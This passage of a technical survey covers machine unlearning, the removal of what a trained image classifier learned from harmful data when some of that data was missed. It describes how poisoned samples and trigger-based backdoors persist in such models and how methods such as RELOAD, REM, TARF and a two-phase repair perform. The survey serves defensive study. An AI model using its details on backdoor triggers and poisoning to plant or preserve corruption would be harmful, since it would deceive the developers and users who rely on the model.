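The method doesn't always reduce accuracy on other data this much. When Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup used it to remove one whole class from a model trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, accuracy on that class fell from 82.26% to 1.76%, while accuracy on the others rose slightly, from 82.56% to 83.15%. A backdoor evidently shares more of its weights with ordinary recognition than that class did. Training on the retained set could restore the lost accuracy, but the harmful examples still in that set would again pull the model toward the backdoor.

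The settings are also hard to choose. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of threshold and strength for each fraction of the harmful data identified, and few both removed the backdoor and preserved overall accuracy. They chose among the combinations by giving equal weight to validation accuracy and the share of forget-set samples whose predicted class had changed. Each run took under two minutes, compared with about 50 minutes for retraining.

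Pawelczyk et al. (2025) concluded in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that unlearning methods were not ready for practical use against poisoned data and offered "limited benefit over retraining". When the forget set is incomplete, even matching retraining would achieve little, because retraining would still use the harmful data that the forget set missed.

### RELOAD: resetting weights before training again

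A more recent method does train on the retained set, and reportedly still works when 90% of the corruption remains there. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, designed RELOAD for organisations that want to delete a person's records at once and unlearn them later. The developer saves the gradient of the total loss over all the training data, G_D, when training ends. After the records are gone, subtracting the gradient over the retained set, G_R, recovers the gradient over the forget set:

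G_F = G_D − G_R

RELOAD takes one ascent step along G_F. It then computes a "knowledge value" for each weight,

KVᵢ = (|G_F,i| + ε) / (|G_D,i| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weights with the lowest values (the bottom tenth in the paper's image-deletion experiments) go back to fresh starting values, and the model trains on the retained set until it converges.

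The ascent step probably contributes little. At the end of successful training G_D is close to zero, so G_F is close to −G_R, and a step up along G_F is almost the same as an ordinary training step on the retained set. This fits what Newatia and colleagues found when they tried to make a digit classifier forget the eights. After the ascent step, the classifier still rated "8" the most likely answer for the example they examined, and its answer changed only after the reset.

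RELOAD's choice of weights to reset is also odd. It treats a small slope on the forget set as a sign that the weight already fits that set well, but a small slope could equally mean that the weight has nothing to do with the set. Selective Synaptic Dampening instead treats a large slope as a sign that a weight matters to the forget set. The two calculations differ, though, because RELOAD sums the slopes before taking their size, which lets them cancel.

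In their corrective tests, Newatia and colleagues ran RELOAD on Goel and colleagues' CIFAR setups with several amounts of corruption. They report high corrected accuracy with only 10% of the corrupted data identified, and better results than the other methods in most settings. This is surprising, because RELOAD's final stage trains on all the missed samples. The model may not have trained long enough to relearn either the ordinary classes fully or the trigger. On the backdoor tests, RELOAD took only about a quarter to a third as long as retraining, and overall accuracy fell by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. If this explanation is right, longer training would restore the backdoor along with the lost accuracy.

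Bad Teacher, which had failed in Goel and colleagues' experiments, did better than RELOAD on the CIFAR-100 backdoor, so the rankings seem to depend on details of the setup. In a variant where the developer corrects the identified samples and returns them to the retained set, RELOAD's overall accuracy on the CIFAR-100 backdoor tests fell from about 74% to about 1%, which is no better than guessing. That result is hard to reconcile with Newatia and colleagues' claim that RELOAD is viable for all the forms of corrective unlearning explored so far.

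### Redirecting what the missed samples teach

Schoepf and colleagues accept that training on the missed samples will teach the model the corruption again. Their method, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), is meant to control where in the network that happens.

REM first adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained model. It then removes the corruption from the original part by training on the forget set alone with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent, and stops once accuracy on the forget set falls below a preset level. This reduces the model's general ability somewhat, so REM restores it by training on all the data, including both the found and the missed corrupted samples. During this repair, every sample passes through the whole original network but only a subset of the new neurons. The forget-set samples all share one subset, while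 every other sample has its own random subset. Because REM keeps removing the corruption from the original part, the shared subset becomes the easiest place to store it, and the corruption from missed samples is meant to end up in the new neurons too. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues followed this process on a backdoor with half the corrupted images identified. The original part of the network initially gave the attacker's label to 99.0% of the corrupted images. After five passes over the data, it did so for around 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

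They also compared methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The results below are averages over ten identified fractions, from 10% to 100%, and three kinds of corruption: random mislabelling, confusion between two classes, and a backdoor. Corrected accuracy is the share of corrupted training images that the model gives their true label.

| Method | Trains on the retained set? | Corrected accuracy | Accuracy on clean test images |
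|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 35.33% | 89.94% |
| Retraining | Yes | 53.61% | 90.46% |
| SCRUB | Yes | 47.09% | 90.71% |
| Gradient ascent | No | 63.98% | 86.97% |
| NPO | No | 64.84% | 87.59% |
| REM | Yes, with redirection | 81.16% | 90.54% |

Plain gradient ascent, which previous comparisons had left out as too weak, corrected about 10 points more than retraining but lost 3.5 points of ordinary accuracy. This is the expected result for a method that doesn't train on the retained data, since nothing counteracts the unlearning. The correction figure is an average, though, and gradient ascent did poorly on the less regular corruptions. REM corrected far more than either method and kept its ordinary accuracy.

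Redirection may not account for most of REM's improvement. A version of REM without the redirection step still reached a corrected accuracy of 77.31%, well above NPO's 64.84%. Much of the gain probably comes from continuing to unlearn the forget set while repairing the model, which counteracts the tendency of training on the retained data to keep the harm in place. REM needs access to the complete training data, and these tests used small images and small networks.

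### When the forget set contains clean samples

These experiments all assume that every sample in the forget set is corrupted. A real audit will also flag some clean samples by mistake, a problem Goel and colleagues left open.

Clean samples mistakenly included in the forget set can cause Potion, a successor to Selective Synaptic Dampening, to dampen too many weights. As Schoepf and colleagues describe it, Potion dampens more and more weights until the model's accuracy on the forget set, measured against the labels in the training data, falls below a preset level. Accuracy should fall because a model without the backdoor will no longer give the attacker's label, but the model should still label clean samples correctly. Suppose that once the backdoor is gone, a ten-class model's predictions match 10% of the corrupted labels and 90% of the clean ones, and the preset level is 30%. If a share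 s of the forget set is clean, accuracy is then 0.1(1 − s) + 0.9s, which is above 30% whenever s is more than a quarter. Potion would then go on dampening weights that the model needs. Tests on standard image benchmarks in 2025 found that clean samples in the forget set can affect both the damage to the model and how well Potion removes the backdoor.

The ratio in Selective Synaptic Dampening should be less affected by scattered mistakes. If half the forget set consists of random clean images, the ratio for a weight that serves only the backdoor falls by half, for example from 50 to 25, which is still above a threshold of 10. Mistakes concentrated in one class would do more harm, because they would also raise the ratios for the weights that recognise that class.

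Wrongly excluding clean data does the least damage when the developer retrains the model. Removing 500 clean images from a training set of 50,000 loses 1% of the data and should barely change the result, unless those images show something rare that the model can't learn from the rest. A developer who can retrain should flag suspicious samples generously, because missing a harmful sample does more damage than losing a clean one. A developer who plans to dampen weights can use a much shorter list, but needs to be more certain that the samples on it are harmful.

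## Finding the missed samples and dropping them from training

Ordinary training on the retained set would be safe if a developer could find the missed samples and leave them out. TARF (TARget-aware Forgetting), which Zhu and colleagues built on representation gravity, tries to do this. It briefly runs gradient ascent on the forget set, checks which other data the ascent has disturbed, and drops that data from all later training.

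### The loss

TARF minimises the sum of two terms:

L = k(t) · [−(1/|F|) Σ ℓ(f(x), y)] + (1/|R|) Σ τ(x, y, t) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The first term is gradient ascent on the forget set, with a strength k(t) that changes with t, the number of passes over the data. The second is fine-tuning on the retained set, except that each sample has a weight τ of either 0 or 1.

The strength of the ascent falls in a straight line:

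k(t) = k · (T − t − t₀) / T

T is the total number of passes, k sets the initial strength and t₀ helps to set when the ascent ends. Zhu and colleagues call this "annealed" forgetting, and they use it because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. Ideally, ascent would stop when that loss reached the level of a model retrained without the data, but a developer can't know that level without retraining. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. Annealing limits how far the ascent can overshoot, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the strength falls on a fixed schedule regardless of the loss. Zhu and colleagues compared a shrinking, a constant and a growing k on two model-mismatch tasks, and the shrinking k came closest to the reference on the forget set.

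The weight τ decides what the model may train on:

τ(x, y, t) = 1 if t ≥ t₁ and I(x) < β, and 0 otherwise

I(x) is the change in the loss on x from the start of unlearning to time t₁, and β is a threshold. The model trains on no retained data until t₁, and after that it trains only on the retained samples that the early ascent barely affected. Under this formula, the selection happens once, so a missed sample whose I(x) falls below β stays in training until the end.

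In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues select whole classes instead of single images. They measure the model's training accuracy on each class before unlearning and again after the first phase, then rank the classes by how much it changed. They give the top-ranked classes a weight of 0.

### "People", pass by pass

For the CIFAR-100 "people" task, Zhu and colleagues use T = 10 and k = 0.05. On the most plausible reading of their other settings, t₁ = 1 and t₀ = 2, with t counted from 0. The run then looks like this:

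| Phase | Passes | k(t) | Boys and girls (1,000 images) | Babies, men and women (1,500) | Other 95 classes (47,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1st | 0.040 | Ascent | Not used | Not used |
| Separation | 2nd to 8th | 0.035 down to 0.005 | Ascent | Left out | Ordinary training |
| Approximate retraining | 9th and 10th | 0 | Not used | Left out | Ordinary training |

**Identification** is a single pass of gradient ascent on the boy and girl classes. Its steps are about as small as those of the ordinary gradient ascent baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' published command for CIFAR-10, the learning rate is 0.01 and k is 0.02, so the ascent starts with an effective step of 0.00016, compared with 0.0001 for the baseline. After this pass, accuracy on babies, men and women should have fallen more than accuracy on the other 95 classes. The fall doesn't have to be large, because only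 the ranking of the classes matters. The developer has specified that the request missed three classes, so TARF drops the three whose accuracy fell most.

In the **separation** phase, TARF continues gradient ascent on boys and girls, more weakly with each pass, while training the model normally on the classes it has kept. Neither term of the loss includes the 1,500 missed images. This phase matters most in model mismatch, where the model gives the target and its legitimate neighbours the same label and has to learn to distinguish them. The 100-class model already has a separate label for each group, so it needs less separation.

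**Approximate retraining** stops the gradient ascent and trains on the remaining 47,500 images, which repairs some of the damage from the first two phases. The full-removal reference trains on the same images but starts from random weights, while TARF starts from the old ones.

Over several runs, the model's final accuracy averaged 0.29% on people, 97.06% on true retained data and 73.27% on test data. The full-removal reference scored 0%, 97.85% and 73.72%. Membership inference classified every image of a person as a non-member for both models, so the average gap between them across the four measures is 0.38 points.

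This result requires the selection step. Without it, in the extreme case where every image of a person has the same gradient, training on the missed images would outweigh the ascent whenever k(t) was below 0.031, as it is from the third pass on.

The ascent may matter more for detection than for forgetting. When the request was complete, plain fine-tuning without any ascent left only 0.67% accuracy on boys and girls, because the model had stopped training on them. Accuracy on babies, men and women would probably fall in the same way once TARF had dropped them. A developer could also run only the identification phase on a copy of the model, have a person check the top-ranked classes, and then retrain from scratch without them. If the list was right, this would produce the full-removal reference.

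### Conflicting settings

Anyone who implements TARF from the 2024 paper has to resolve some contradictions. The first is in the formula for k(t), which reaches zero when t = T − t₀ and then becomes negative. With the settings above, k(t) is zero in the ninth pass and −0.005 in the tenth. A negative k reverses the ascent, so the model would train on boys and girls again. Because the forget set has only 1,000 images, even this small weight would make each one count about a quarter as much as an ordinary retained image. According to an unofficial summary of the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues now replace negative values with zero. The near-zero accuracy on people in the 2024 results suggests that their code already avoided the problem.

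The phase times are also inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues describe t₀ in the main text as the time when ascent ends, but in the formula it is the number of passes left when ascent ends. One appendix gives t₀ = 1 and t₁ = 2 for the two tasks with false-retain data, while another gives t₁ = 1 and t₀ = 2. If t₀ were the time when ascent ends, the first pair of values would end ascent before retained training began, eliminating the separation phase. The pseudocode gives a third version, in which retained training starts at t₀ instead of t₁.

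The published command supports the reading in which the last two passes have no ascent. It runs ten passes with a setting called "no-l1-epochs" at 2. The name evidently comes from the code of Jia and colleagues, on which Zhu and colleagues built theirs. Jia and colleagues' method adds a penalty to fine-tuning, so the setting seems to be the number of passes without the extra term.

### Results with an incomplete request

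The table shows the average gap to the full-removal reference, in percentage points. The first four columns contain the figures that the unofficial summary attributes to the 2026 version, and the last column contains the 2024 averages over several runs. SalUn (Saliency Unlearning) trains the model on random labels for the forget set, changing only the weights with the largest gradients on that set.

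| Task | Gradient ascent | SalUn | SCRUB | TARF | TARF, 2024 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target mismatch, CIFAR-10 | 20.80 | 25.38 | 25.53 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| Target mismatch, CIFAR-100 | 8.86 | 27.35 | 29.90 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Data mismatch, CIFAR-10 | 5.89 | 24.75 | 46.76 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Data mismatch, CIFAR-100 | 2.43 | 36.89 | 45.54 | 1.17 | 1.61 |

TARF is far ahead in target mismatch. In data mismatch on CIFAR-100, where gradient ascent already removes most of the missed data, TARF lowers accuracy on people to 0%, compared with an average of 6.98% for gradient ascent. However, its accuracy on true retained data is also lower, averaging 95.80% against 97.78%. TARF is also much slower. On the CIFAR-100 "people" task with the 100-class model, it took about 9% of the time for retraining, roughly the same as fine-tuning, while gradient ascent took about 0.1%.

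The SCRUB figures changed a great deal between versions. In the 2024 paper, SCRUB left the CIFAR-10 model with 3.64% accuracy on true retained data in target mismatch, worse than random guessing, and its gap was 62.62. Zhu and colleagues presumably found better settings for it later, but it is still far from the full-removal reference, as any method will be if it treats the missed classes as data to keep.

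In the 2024 version, Zhu and colleagues also varied how much of the target the request named. These tests all use the 100-class model.

| Classes named | Identified fraction | Gradient ascent gap | TARF gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 18.34 | 0.73 |
| 2 of 7 | 29% | 16.75 | 0.74 |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 8.95 | 0.38 |
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 15.12 | 0.43 |

TARF brought accuracy on the whole seven-class target (people plus the two most similar classes) to 0%. It must have found all the missed classes, because one class left in training at around 97% accuracy would have raised accuracy on the target by about 14 points.

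Two small problems in the seven-class test don't change the outcome. Zhu and colleagues report a gap of 16.75 for gradient ascent, but the four scores they print give 16.18. Their reference scores are also identical to those for the five-class target, so they seem not to have trained a new reference without the two extra classes.

These comparisons favor TARF because it is given the number of classes the request missed, while the baselines treat every class outside the forget set as worth keeping. Fine-tuning with the same three classes left out would be a stronger baseline. When the request is complete, TARF does only slightly better than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, with a gap of 1.21 against 1.49, and SCRUB does better than both, with a gap of 0.64.

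### Leaving the missed data out or pushing against it

Once TARF has found the missed classes, it could add them to the forget set and apply gradient ascent to them too. Zhu and colleagues compared this with leaving the classes out of training in the target mismatch setting. Both options unlearned the target about equally well, but leaving the classes out preserved more accuracy on the true retained data.

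The likely reason is that ascent changes features that other classes also use. For example, a model needs some of the same features to recognise a man and a chimpanzee, and raising the loss on 1,500 more images would disturb those features further. Leaving the images out of training avoids this. The explanation is consistent with a test of the ascent strength k on a complete CIFAR-100 request, where k around 0.05 worked well and larger values lowered retained accuracy and widened the gap.

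Leaving data out is also safer than gradient ascent when the selection is wrong. If TARF mistakenly drops a legitimate class, the model gradually forgets it through lack of training, whereas ascent would directly increase the model's loss on that class.

### What the developer has to know in advance

In target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer knows how many of the retained classes belong to the target. In the "people" example, the correct number is three, and the effect of a wrong number can be estimated. If the developer says two, one of the missed classes stays in training and keeps about 97% accuracy, which leaves about 19% accuracy on the target as a whole. If the developer says four, TARF drops one legitimate class, and accuracy on the true retained data falls by about one point. The first error widens the average gap by about five points or more, and the second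 by less than half a point. Guessing high is therefore better for a developer who cares mainly about removal, although the model then loses almost all its accuracy on the wrongly dropped class.

Zhu and colleagues estimate the threshold β from the ranking of the losses and "the prior information about the specific unlearning request". The prior information is needed because model mismatch and data mismatch start from the same model, forget set and retained set, so the same ascent affects the images of babies, men and women identically in both cases. Yet TARF should keep those images under model mismatch and drop them under data mismatch.

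The method succeeds in both settings. In model mismatch on CIFAR-100, its accuracy on boys and girls averages 84.78%, close to the reference's 88.22%, and in data mismatch its accuracy on people is 0%. But the data alone can't have determined which outcome to aim for. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the method to the task, setting k to 0.5 for model mismatch and 0.05 for data mismatch. Representation gravity can show which data is close to the forget set, but somebody still has to decide how far the target extends.

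Selecting whole classes makes the search much easier. To find the missed people, TARF chooses three classes out of 98, which allows about 152,000 combinations. On CIFAR-10, it chooses one class out of nine, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time. Each class score is also an average over hundreds of images, so the noise in individual images largely cancels out. Selecting whole classes wouldn't work for corrupted samples that an audit missed, since there could be a few in every class.

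The ranking can fail even with whole classes. For some CIFAR-100 superclasses, the missed classes were not all among the ten most affected. TARF would drop only the top three, so it would certainly have kept some of the target in those cases. Zhu and colleagues regard overlapping superclasses, such as "aquatic mammals" and "fish", as unsuitable for this kind of request. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a person making a real request won't first check whether their categories match the network's groupings. The 2026 version reportedly includes a success on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with a target of three classes of fish. This is some evidence that the difficulty depends on the data set and the model as well as on the concept.

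The CIFAR-10 "vehicle" target raises a related problem. Zhu and colleagues paired the classes by how similar their features seemed, so a method that looks for similar features should do well on this target. Under the everyday meaning of "vehicle", the request would also have missed airplanes and ships. These look much less like cars, and the network could easily place them further from cars than some class the developer wants to keep.

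### Selecting individual samples

Zhu and colleagues also describe a variant, TARF-I, that doesn't need class labels to find the missed data. It records the loss on every training sample before unlearning, measures it again after the identification phase, and ranks the samples by how much their loss changed. Samples above the threshold get a weight of 0, and the rest of the method is unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues tried the variant on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They wanted the model to stop producing a class of images in response to a prompt such as "a photo of a tench" (a freshwater fish). The forget set contained only some of the images of that class, and the rest were mixed into the remaining data. A second test used the English springer, a breed of dog. They compared the results with those of the original model and an existing unlearning method that treated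 the incomplete labels as complete. Their evidence is grids of sample images, which they present as a sign of potential. They don't report how often the unlearned model still generates a tench or how many of the missed images the selection found, so the demonstration shows that the variant can run on a generative model but not how reliable it is.

Individual selection is harder because missed samples are usually rare. If the loss change put 90% of the missed images of people above the threshold, along with only 5% of the legitimate images, it would be a good detector. But with 47,500 legitimate images and only 1,500 missed ones, TARF-I would drop 2,375 legitimate images and 1,350 missed ones. Nearly two-thirds of the dropped images would be harmless, and 150 missed images would remain in training. Losing scattered legitimate images may do little damage. The 150 remaining missed images are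 a bigger concern, since in Goel and colleagues' experiments a backdoor persisted after retraining when only 100 corrupted images remained.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Finding the harmful samples that the forget set missed is a form of positive-unlabelled learning, which statisticians have studied for decades. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from some examples known to belong to a category (the positives) and a larger collection of unlabelled examples, some of which also belong to it. No examples are labelled as outside the category. In unlearning, the forget set supplies the positives and the retained set is the unlabelled mixture.

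Zhu and colleagues divide the existing methods into two families. Methods in the first family pick out unlabelled examples that are almost certainly positive or negative, and then train on those. TARF works similarly: its identification phase selects reliable negatives, the retained samples that ascent barely affects, and its later phases train on them.

The second family doesn't try to sort the examples. It corrects for the hidden positives on average, using an estimate of how common they are. The idea carries over to unlearning with a little algebra. Let π be the share of the retained set that is false-retain data, and write L_R, L_missed and L_true for the average loss on the whole retained set, on the missed samples and on true retained data. Then

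L_R = π L_missed + (1 − π) L_true

and therefore

(1 − π) L_true = L_R − π L_missed

The developer wants to minimise the left-hand side but can't compute L_missed. If the forget set is a random sample of the target, however, the average loss on the forget set, L_F, should be close to it:

(1 − π) L_true ≈ L_R − π L_F

Minimising the right-hand side means fine-tuning on the whole retained set while running gradient ascent on the forget set with weight π. In principle, this cancels the influence of the missed samples without finding any of them. For the "people" example, π is 3.1%, the same value at which the opposing effects balanced in the extreme case above.

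Boys and girls aren't a random sample of people, so their loss is a poor substitute for the loss on babies or men. The random audit that Goel and colleagues imagine fits the algebra better. In both settings, though, the approximation holds only while the model responds similarly to found and missed samples. When training raises the loss on one group and lowers it on the other, a large network can learn to distinguish them. For example, it can memorise the missed samples individually, and L_F then stops tracking L_missed.

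The two families need similar prior knowledge. The correction requires π, and TARF requires the number of missed classes, which provides the same information when all classes are the same size. π can be difficult to estimate, but a random audit would help. If the developer checked 5,000 randomly chosen training samples and found 50 corrupted ones, they could estimate that about 1% of the training set was corrupt.

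### When the found samples can't reveal the rest

Goel and colleagues' doubts about small samples, high dimensions and subtle corruption apply most directly to detecting the missed samples from the found ones. Detection should be easy with many samples, few dimensions and an obvious corruption, but they expect realistic cases to be close to the opposite extreme. The learning theory results they cite are lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can succeed in every case with fewer than a certain number of examples.

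Linear rules show why the number of dimensions matters. A linear rule multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A CIFAR image contains 3,072 numbers, so the rule has 3,072 weights. With that many weights, a linear rule can split almost any 500 images into any two groups, even random ones. A rule that perfectly separates the found samples from a few hundred clean ones may therefore have nothing to do with the corruption. The developer needs either many more examples or a good reason to consider only a narrow set of rules.

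Those bounds describe the worst case, and a particular corruption can be much easier to detect. The backdoor in Goel and colleagues' own tests turns 0.3% of the pixels white, which is about three pixels in a CIFAR image. A developer who guessed that the trigger was some fixed set of three white pixels would have about 178 million sets to consider. If each wrong set were white in one image out of ten, independently from image to image, ten corrupted images would be enough to rule out nearly all of them. Making the right guess is harder, and Goel and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't know what kind of corruption to expect. An attacker can also choose a trigger that is much harder to describe.

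TARF uses the trained model to narrow the search. It reduces each class to one number, the change in accuracy after a short gradient ascent, and compares 98 of these instead of looking for a rule over 3,072 numbers. This works when the model already represents the missed data much as it represents the forget set. It should fail on random mislabelling, because the errors are unrelated and ascent on the found samples would reveal little about the others. TARF-I could work well on a backdoor, because images with the same trigger and the same false label should have similar gradients. Zhu and colleagues tested classes and concepts, so it remains unclear whether the method would work on corrupted data.

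Removing the effect of harmful data doesn't always require detecting all of it. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the CIFAR backdoors without finding the missed images. It used the found images only to identify which weights stored the backdoor, which can be easier than deciding whether each image in the retained set has been tampered with.

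## Protecting legitimate data that resembles the target

Unlearning the forget set can affect a missed harmful sample and a harmless look-alike in the same way, because both share features with the forget set. A developer who wants to remove the harmful sample and keep the harmless one can't rely on similarity alone to tell them apart.

### The same baby pictures under two requests

Suppose the CIFAR-100 superclass model unlearns boys and girls. If the target is "people", the 500 baby images are false-retain data, and the reference model's accuracy on them should be 0%. If the target is only "boy" and "girl", the baby images are legitimate neighbours, and the reference model's accuracy on them should be close to 100%.

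After gradient ascent, the model's combined accuracy on babies, men and women is about 5%. If its accuracy on babies alone is similar, that is about 5 points from the correct value under the first request and more than 90 points from it under the second.

No algorithm can do well on both requests unless someone tells it which one it is handling, because the model and the data are the same in both. If the correct accuracy on babies is 0% for one request and 98% for the other, any single result will be wrong by at least 49 points for one of them.

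Zhu and colleagues ran both tasks on the superclass model. The table shows the average gap from the correct reference, in percentage points, over several runs.

| Method | Target is "boy" and "girl" | Target is "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.34 | 43.25 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.18 | 2.75 |
| SalUn | 19.71 | 39.42 |
| TARF | 2.37 | 1.61 |

Fine-tuning works much better than gradient ascent when the data resembling the target is legitimate, but much worse when that data is harmful. TARF does well on both tasks, but with different settings for each.

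### Over-forgetting

When the target is only boys and girls, gradient ascent drives accuracy on their images down to 6.78%, far below the reference's 88.22%.

This mistake, which gradient ascent introduced, counts as over-forgetting. Unlearning should remove only what the model learned from the deleted images, and a model trained without those images can still recognise most boys and girls as people.

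The membership inference scores are also misleading. The attack classifies 97.78% of the boy and girl images as non-members after gradient ascent, compared with 25.78% for the reference. That score is too far from the reference's to count as a success. Someone who noticed that the classifier failed on almost every image of a person could also guess what somebody had tried to delete.

Most of the harm doesn't show up in average accuracy on the retained data. After gradient ascent, the model scores 94.83% on the 98 retained classes, less than four points below the reference, even though it misclassifies nearly all the babies, men and women. On CIFAR-10, similar damage to trucks is easier to see because they are one of only nine retained classes. Retained accuracy there is 86.99%, compared with 99.58% for the reference.

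The problem also appeared across three architectures, where gradient ascent left between 0% and 9% accuracy on the boys and girls, while the references scored 87% to 88%. Later training can repair much of this damage if the developer knows which data was affected. In their slides, Zhu and colleagues call the effect on entangled data unavoidable, which may be true while the ascent is running.

### Unlearning first and repairing afterwards

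*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the retained data into two sets. The adjacent set contains samples closely related to the forget set, such as the other classes in its superclass, and the remote set contains the rest. The method's first phase reduces the model's performance on the adjacent set, and its second phase restores it.

**The first phase** raises the loss on the forget set, L_F, while holding the loss on the remote data at its original level. Write e for the amount by which the remote loss exceeds that level. The method minimises an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to enforce a constraint during optimisation:

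−L_F + λe + (μ/2)e²

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues set μ to 10 and start λ at zero. After each step, λ increases by μe. For example, if the remote loss stays 0.02 too high, λ grows by 0.2 per step until it is large enough to bring the loss back down. This way, the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed balance between forgetting and retention. Cheng and colleagues also cap the loss on each forget-set image at 10, because gradient ascent otherwise has no stopping point.

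The first phase does not use the adjacent data. When Cheng and colleagues also held the loss on that data fixed, the model still recognised 7.13% of the forget set. Without that constraint, accuracy on the adjacent data apparently falls to 0.10% before the repair begins.

**The second phase** trains on the adjacent data, but it first removes the part of each step that would affect the other two groups:

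θ′ = θ − η (g_adj − P g_adj)

Here g_adj is the gradient of the adjacent loss, and P g_adj is its component in the span of the forget-loss and remote-loss gradients. The remainder is at right angles to both gradients, so by the first-order rule a small step along it barely changes either loss.

The earlier linear model shows how this works when there is no remote data. The gradient of the forget-set example points along (1, 0), and that of the near example points along (0.9, 0.4). Removing the part of the near example's gradient that lies along the forget-set gradient leaves (0, 0.4). A step against this remainder lowers the near example's loss about a sixth as fast as ordinary training would, without changing the loss on the forget-set example. Examples more similar to the forget set leave a smaller remainder, so they are slower to repair.

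The model can relearn some forget-set images even when the average forget loss stays constant. Suppose two images each have a loss of 5. If one loss falls to 0 and the other rises to 10, the average is still 5, but the model recognises the first image again. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this happened because training on the adjacent data also lowered the loss on the forget-set images most like it.

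They prevent it with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which compares whole distributions of losses. For N images, sort the losses at the end of the first phase as a₁ to a_N and the current losses as b₁ to b_N. Then

W₂² = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

In the two-image example, W₂² is 25 even though the average hasn't moved. The second phase replaces the forget loss in its projection with (1 − α)L_F + αW₂², where α is 0.5.

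Accuracy on the forget set rose back to 18.87% without the Wasserstein term, but was 0% with it. However, the term also lowered accuracy on adjacent test images from 87.00% to 78.17%. Cheng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the forget set the model can recover. The limit is about 2% when there are 20 labels, every forget-set image has a loss of at least 10 after the first phase, and the combined loss stays almost constant from then on.

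### The aquarium fish experiment

The main test uses a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. The forget set is the class "aquarium fish". Flatfish, rays, sharks and trout form the adjacent set, and the other 95 classes form the remote set.

The table includes two methods not discussed so far. MUNBa treats forgetting and retention as two players bargaining over each update. DELETE separates the two aims and trains the model to imitate adjusted versions of its own earlier outputs. The sparse version of fine-tuning, from Jia and colleagues, adds a penalty on large weights.

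| Method | Aquarium fish, training images | Other fish, training images | Other fish, test images | Remote classes, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.99% | 100.00% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| Retraining | 38.40% | 99.98% | 83.92% | 83.37% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.67% | 99.47% | 77.83% | 83.89% |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 55.93% | 98.48% | 82.42% | 84.64% |
| Gradient ascent | 70.53% | 72.75% | 59.00% | 80.57% |
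| MUNBa | 33.80% | 92.17% | 69.75% | 75.32% |
| SCRUB | 4.47% | 58.65% | 54.75% | 75.42% |
| SalUn | 3.20% | 52.27% | 34.90% | 71.78% |
| DELETE | 0.00% | 3.57% | 2.83% | 82.09% |
| Two-phase method | 0.00% | 98.17% | 78.17% | 81.10% |

Only the two-phase method eliminates recognition of aquarium fish while preserving recognition of the other fish. DELETE forgets aquarium fish just as thoroughly, but it also removes almost all recognition of the other fish, and a test on the remote classes would barely reveal this loss. The two-phase method took 14.2 minutes, compared with 70.1 minutes for retraining.

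Whether 0% is the right outcome depends on the purpose of the request. The retrained model still labels 38.40% of the aquarium fish "fish", so by that standard the two-phase method over-forgets, as gradient ascent did with the boys and girls. Averaged over the four columns, the two-phase method differs from the retrained model by about 12 points, and sparse fine-tuning differs from it by about 5. Cheng and colleagues aimed for maximal forgetting, which they consider suitable for offensive content and social bias. For a privacy request, the retrained model is the better standard.

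The two standards are closer in Cheng and colleagues' language experiment. They trained a classifier on sentences about social groups after labelling every sentence about LGBTQ people "normal", including the toxic ones. The mislabelled toxic sentences were the forget set, and the non-toxic sentences about the same group were the adjacent set. The two-phase method lowered agreement with the false labels from 85.06% to 11.95% and kept 88.88% accuracy on the non-toxic sentences. Retraining did better on both, with 8.58% agreement and 93.71% accuracy.

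The repair is harder when the legitimate data resembles the target more closely. In a test on celebrity photographs, the forget set and its neighbours shared gender and expression labels and differed only in age or eyeglasses. Test accuracy on the neighbours fell from 89.93% to 75.05%, and the model still recognised 25.48% of the held-out faces of the kind it was supposed to forget.

### When the adjacent set contains missed data

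Cheng and colleagues assume that all adjacent data is worth keeping. They didn't test a case where some of it is harmful, but the equations suggest that the second phase would restore the harmful part.

Suppose the target is "people" and the forget set names only boys and girls. Dividing the data by superclass puts every baby, man and woman in the adjacent set. The first phase would probably remove most of the model's ability to recognise them, as desired, but the second would then restore it. If the accuracies matched those in the fish experiment, the model would score 0% on boys and girls and about 98% on the other three classes, an average of 59% across the whole target. Plain gradient ascent, which has no repair phase, left about 7% accuracy.

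Moving the missed images to the remote set wouldn't help, because the first phase would then protect them from the start. Even leaving them out of both sets might not be enough. If the target is "children", a developer could correctly restore only the men and women. But training the model to label adults "people" would probably restore some of its accuracy on babies too, since they share the label and many features. The projection wouldn't prevent this, because it only blocks relearning of images in the forget set.

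Cheng and colleagues tested mistakes in the division between remote and adjacent samples. They moved 20% of the remote samples into the adjacent set in one run, and 20% of the adjacent samples into the remote set in another. Accuracy on the forget-set training images stayed at 0% both times. But all the misplaced samples were legitimate, so the test doesn't cover false-retain data.

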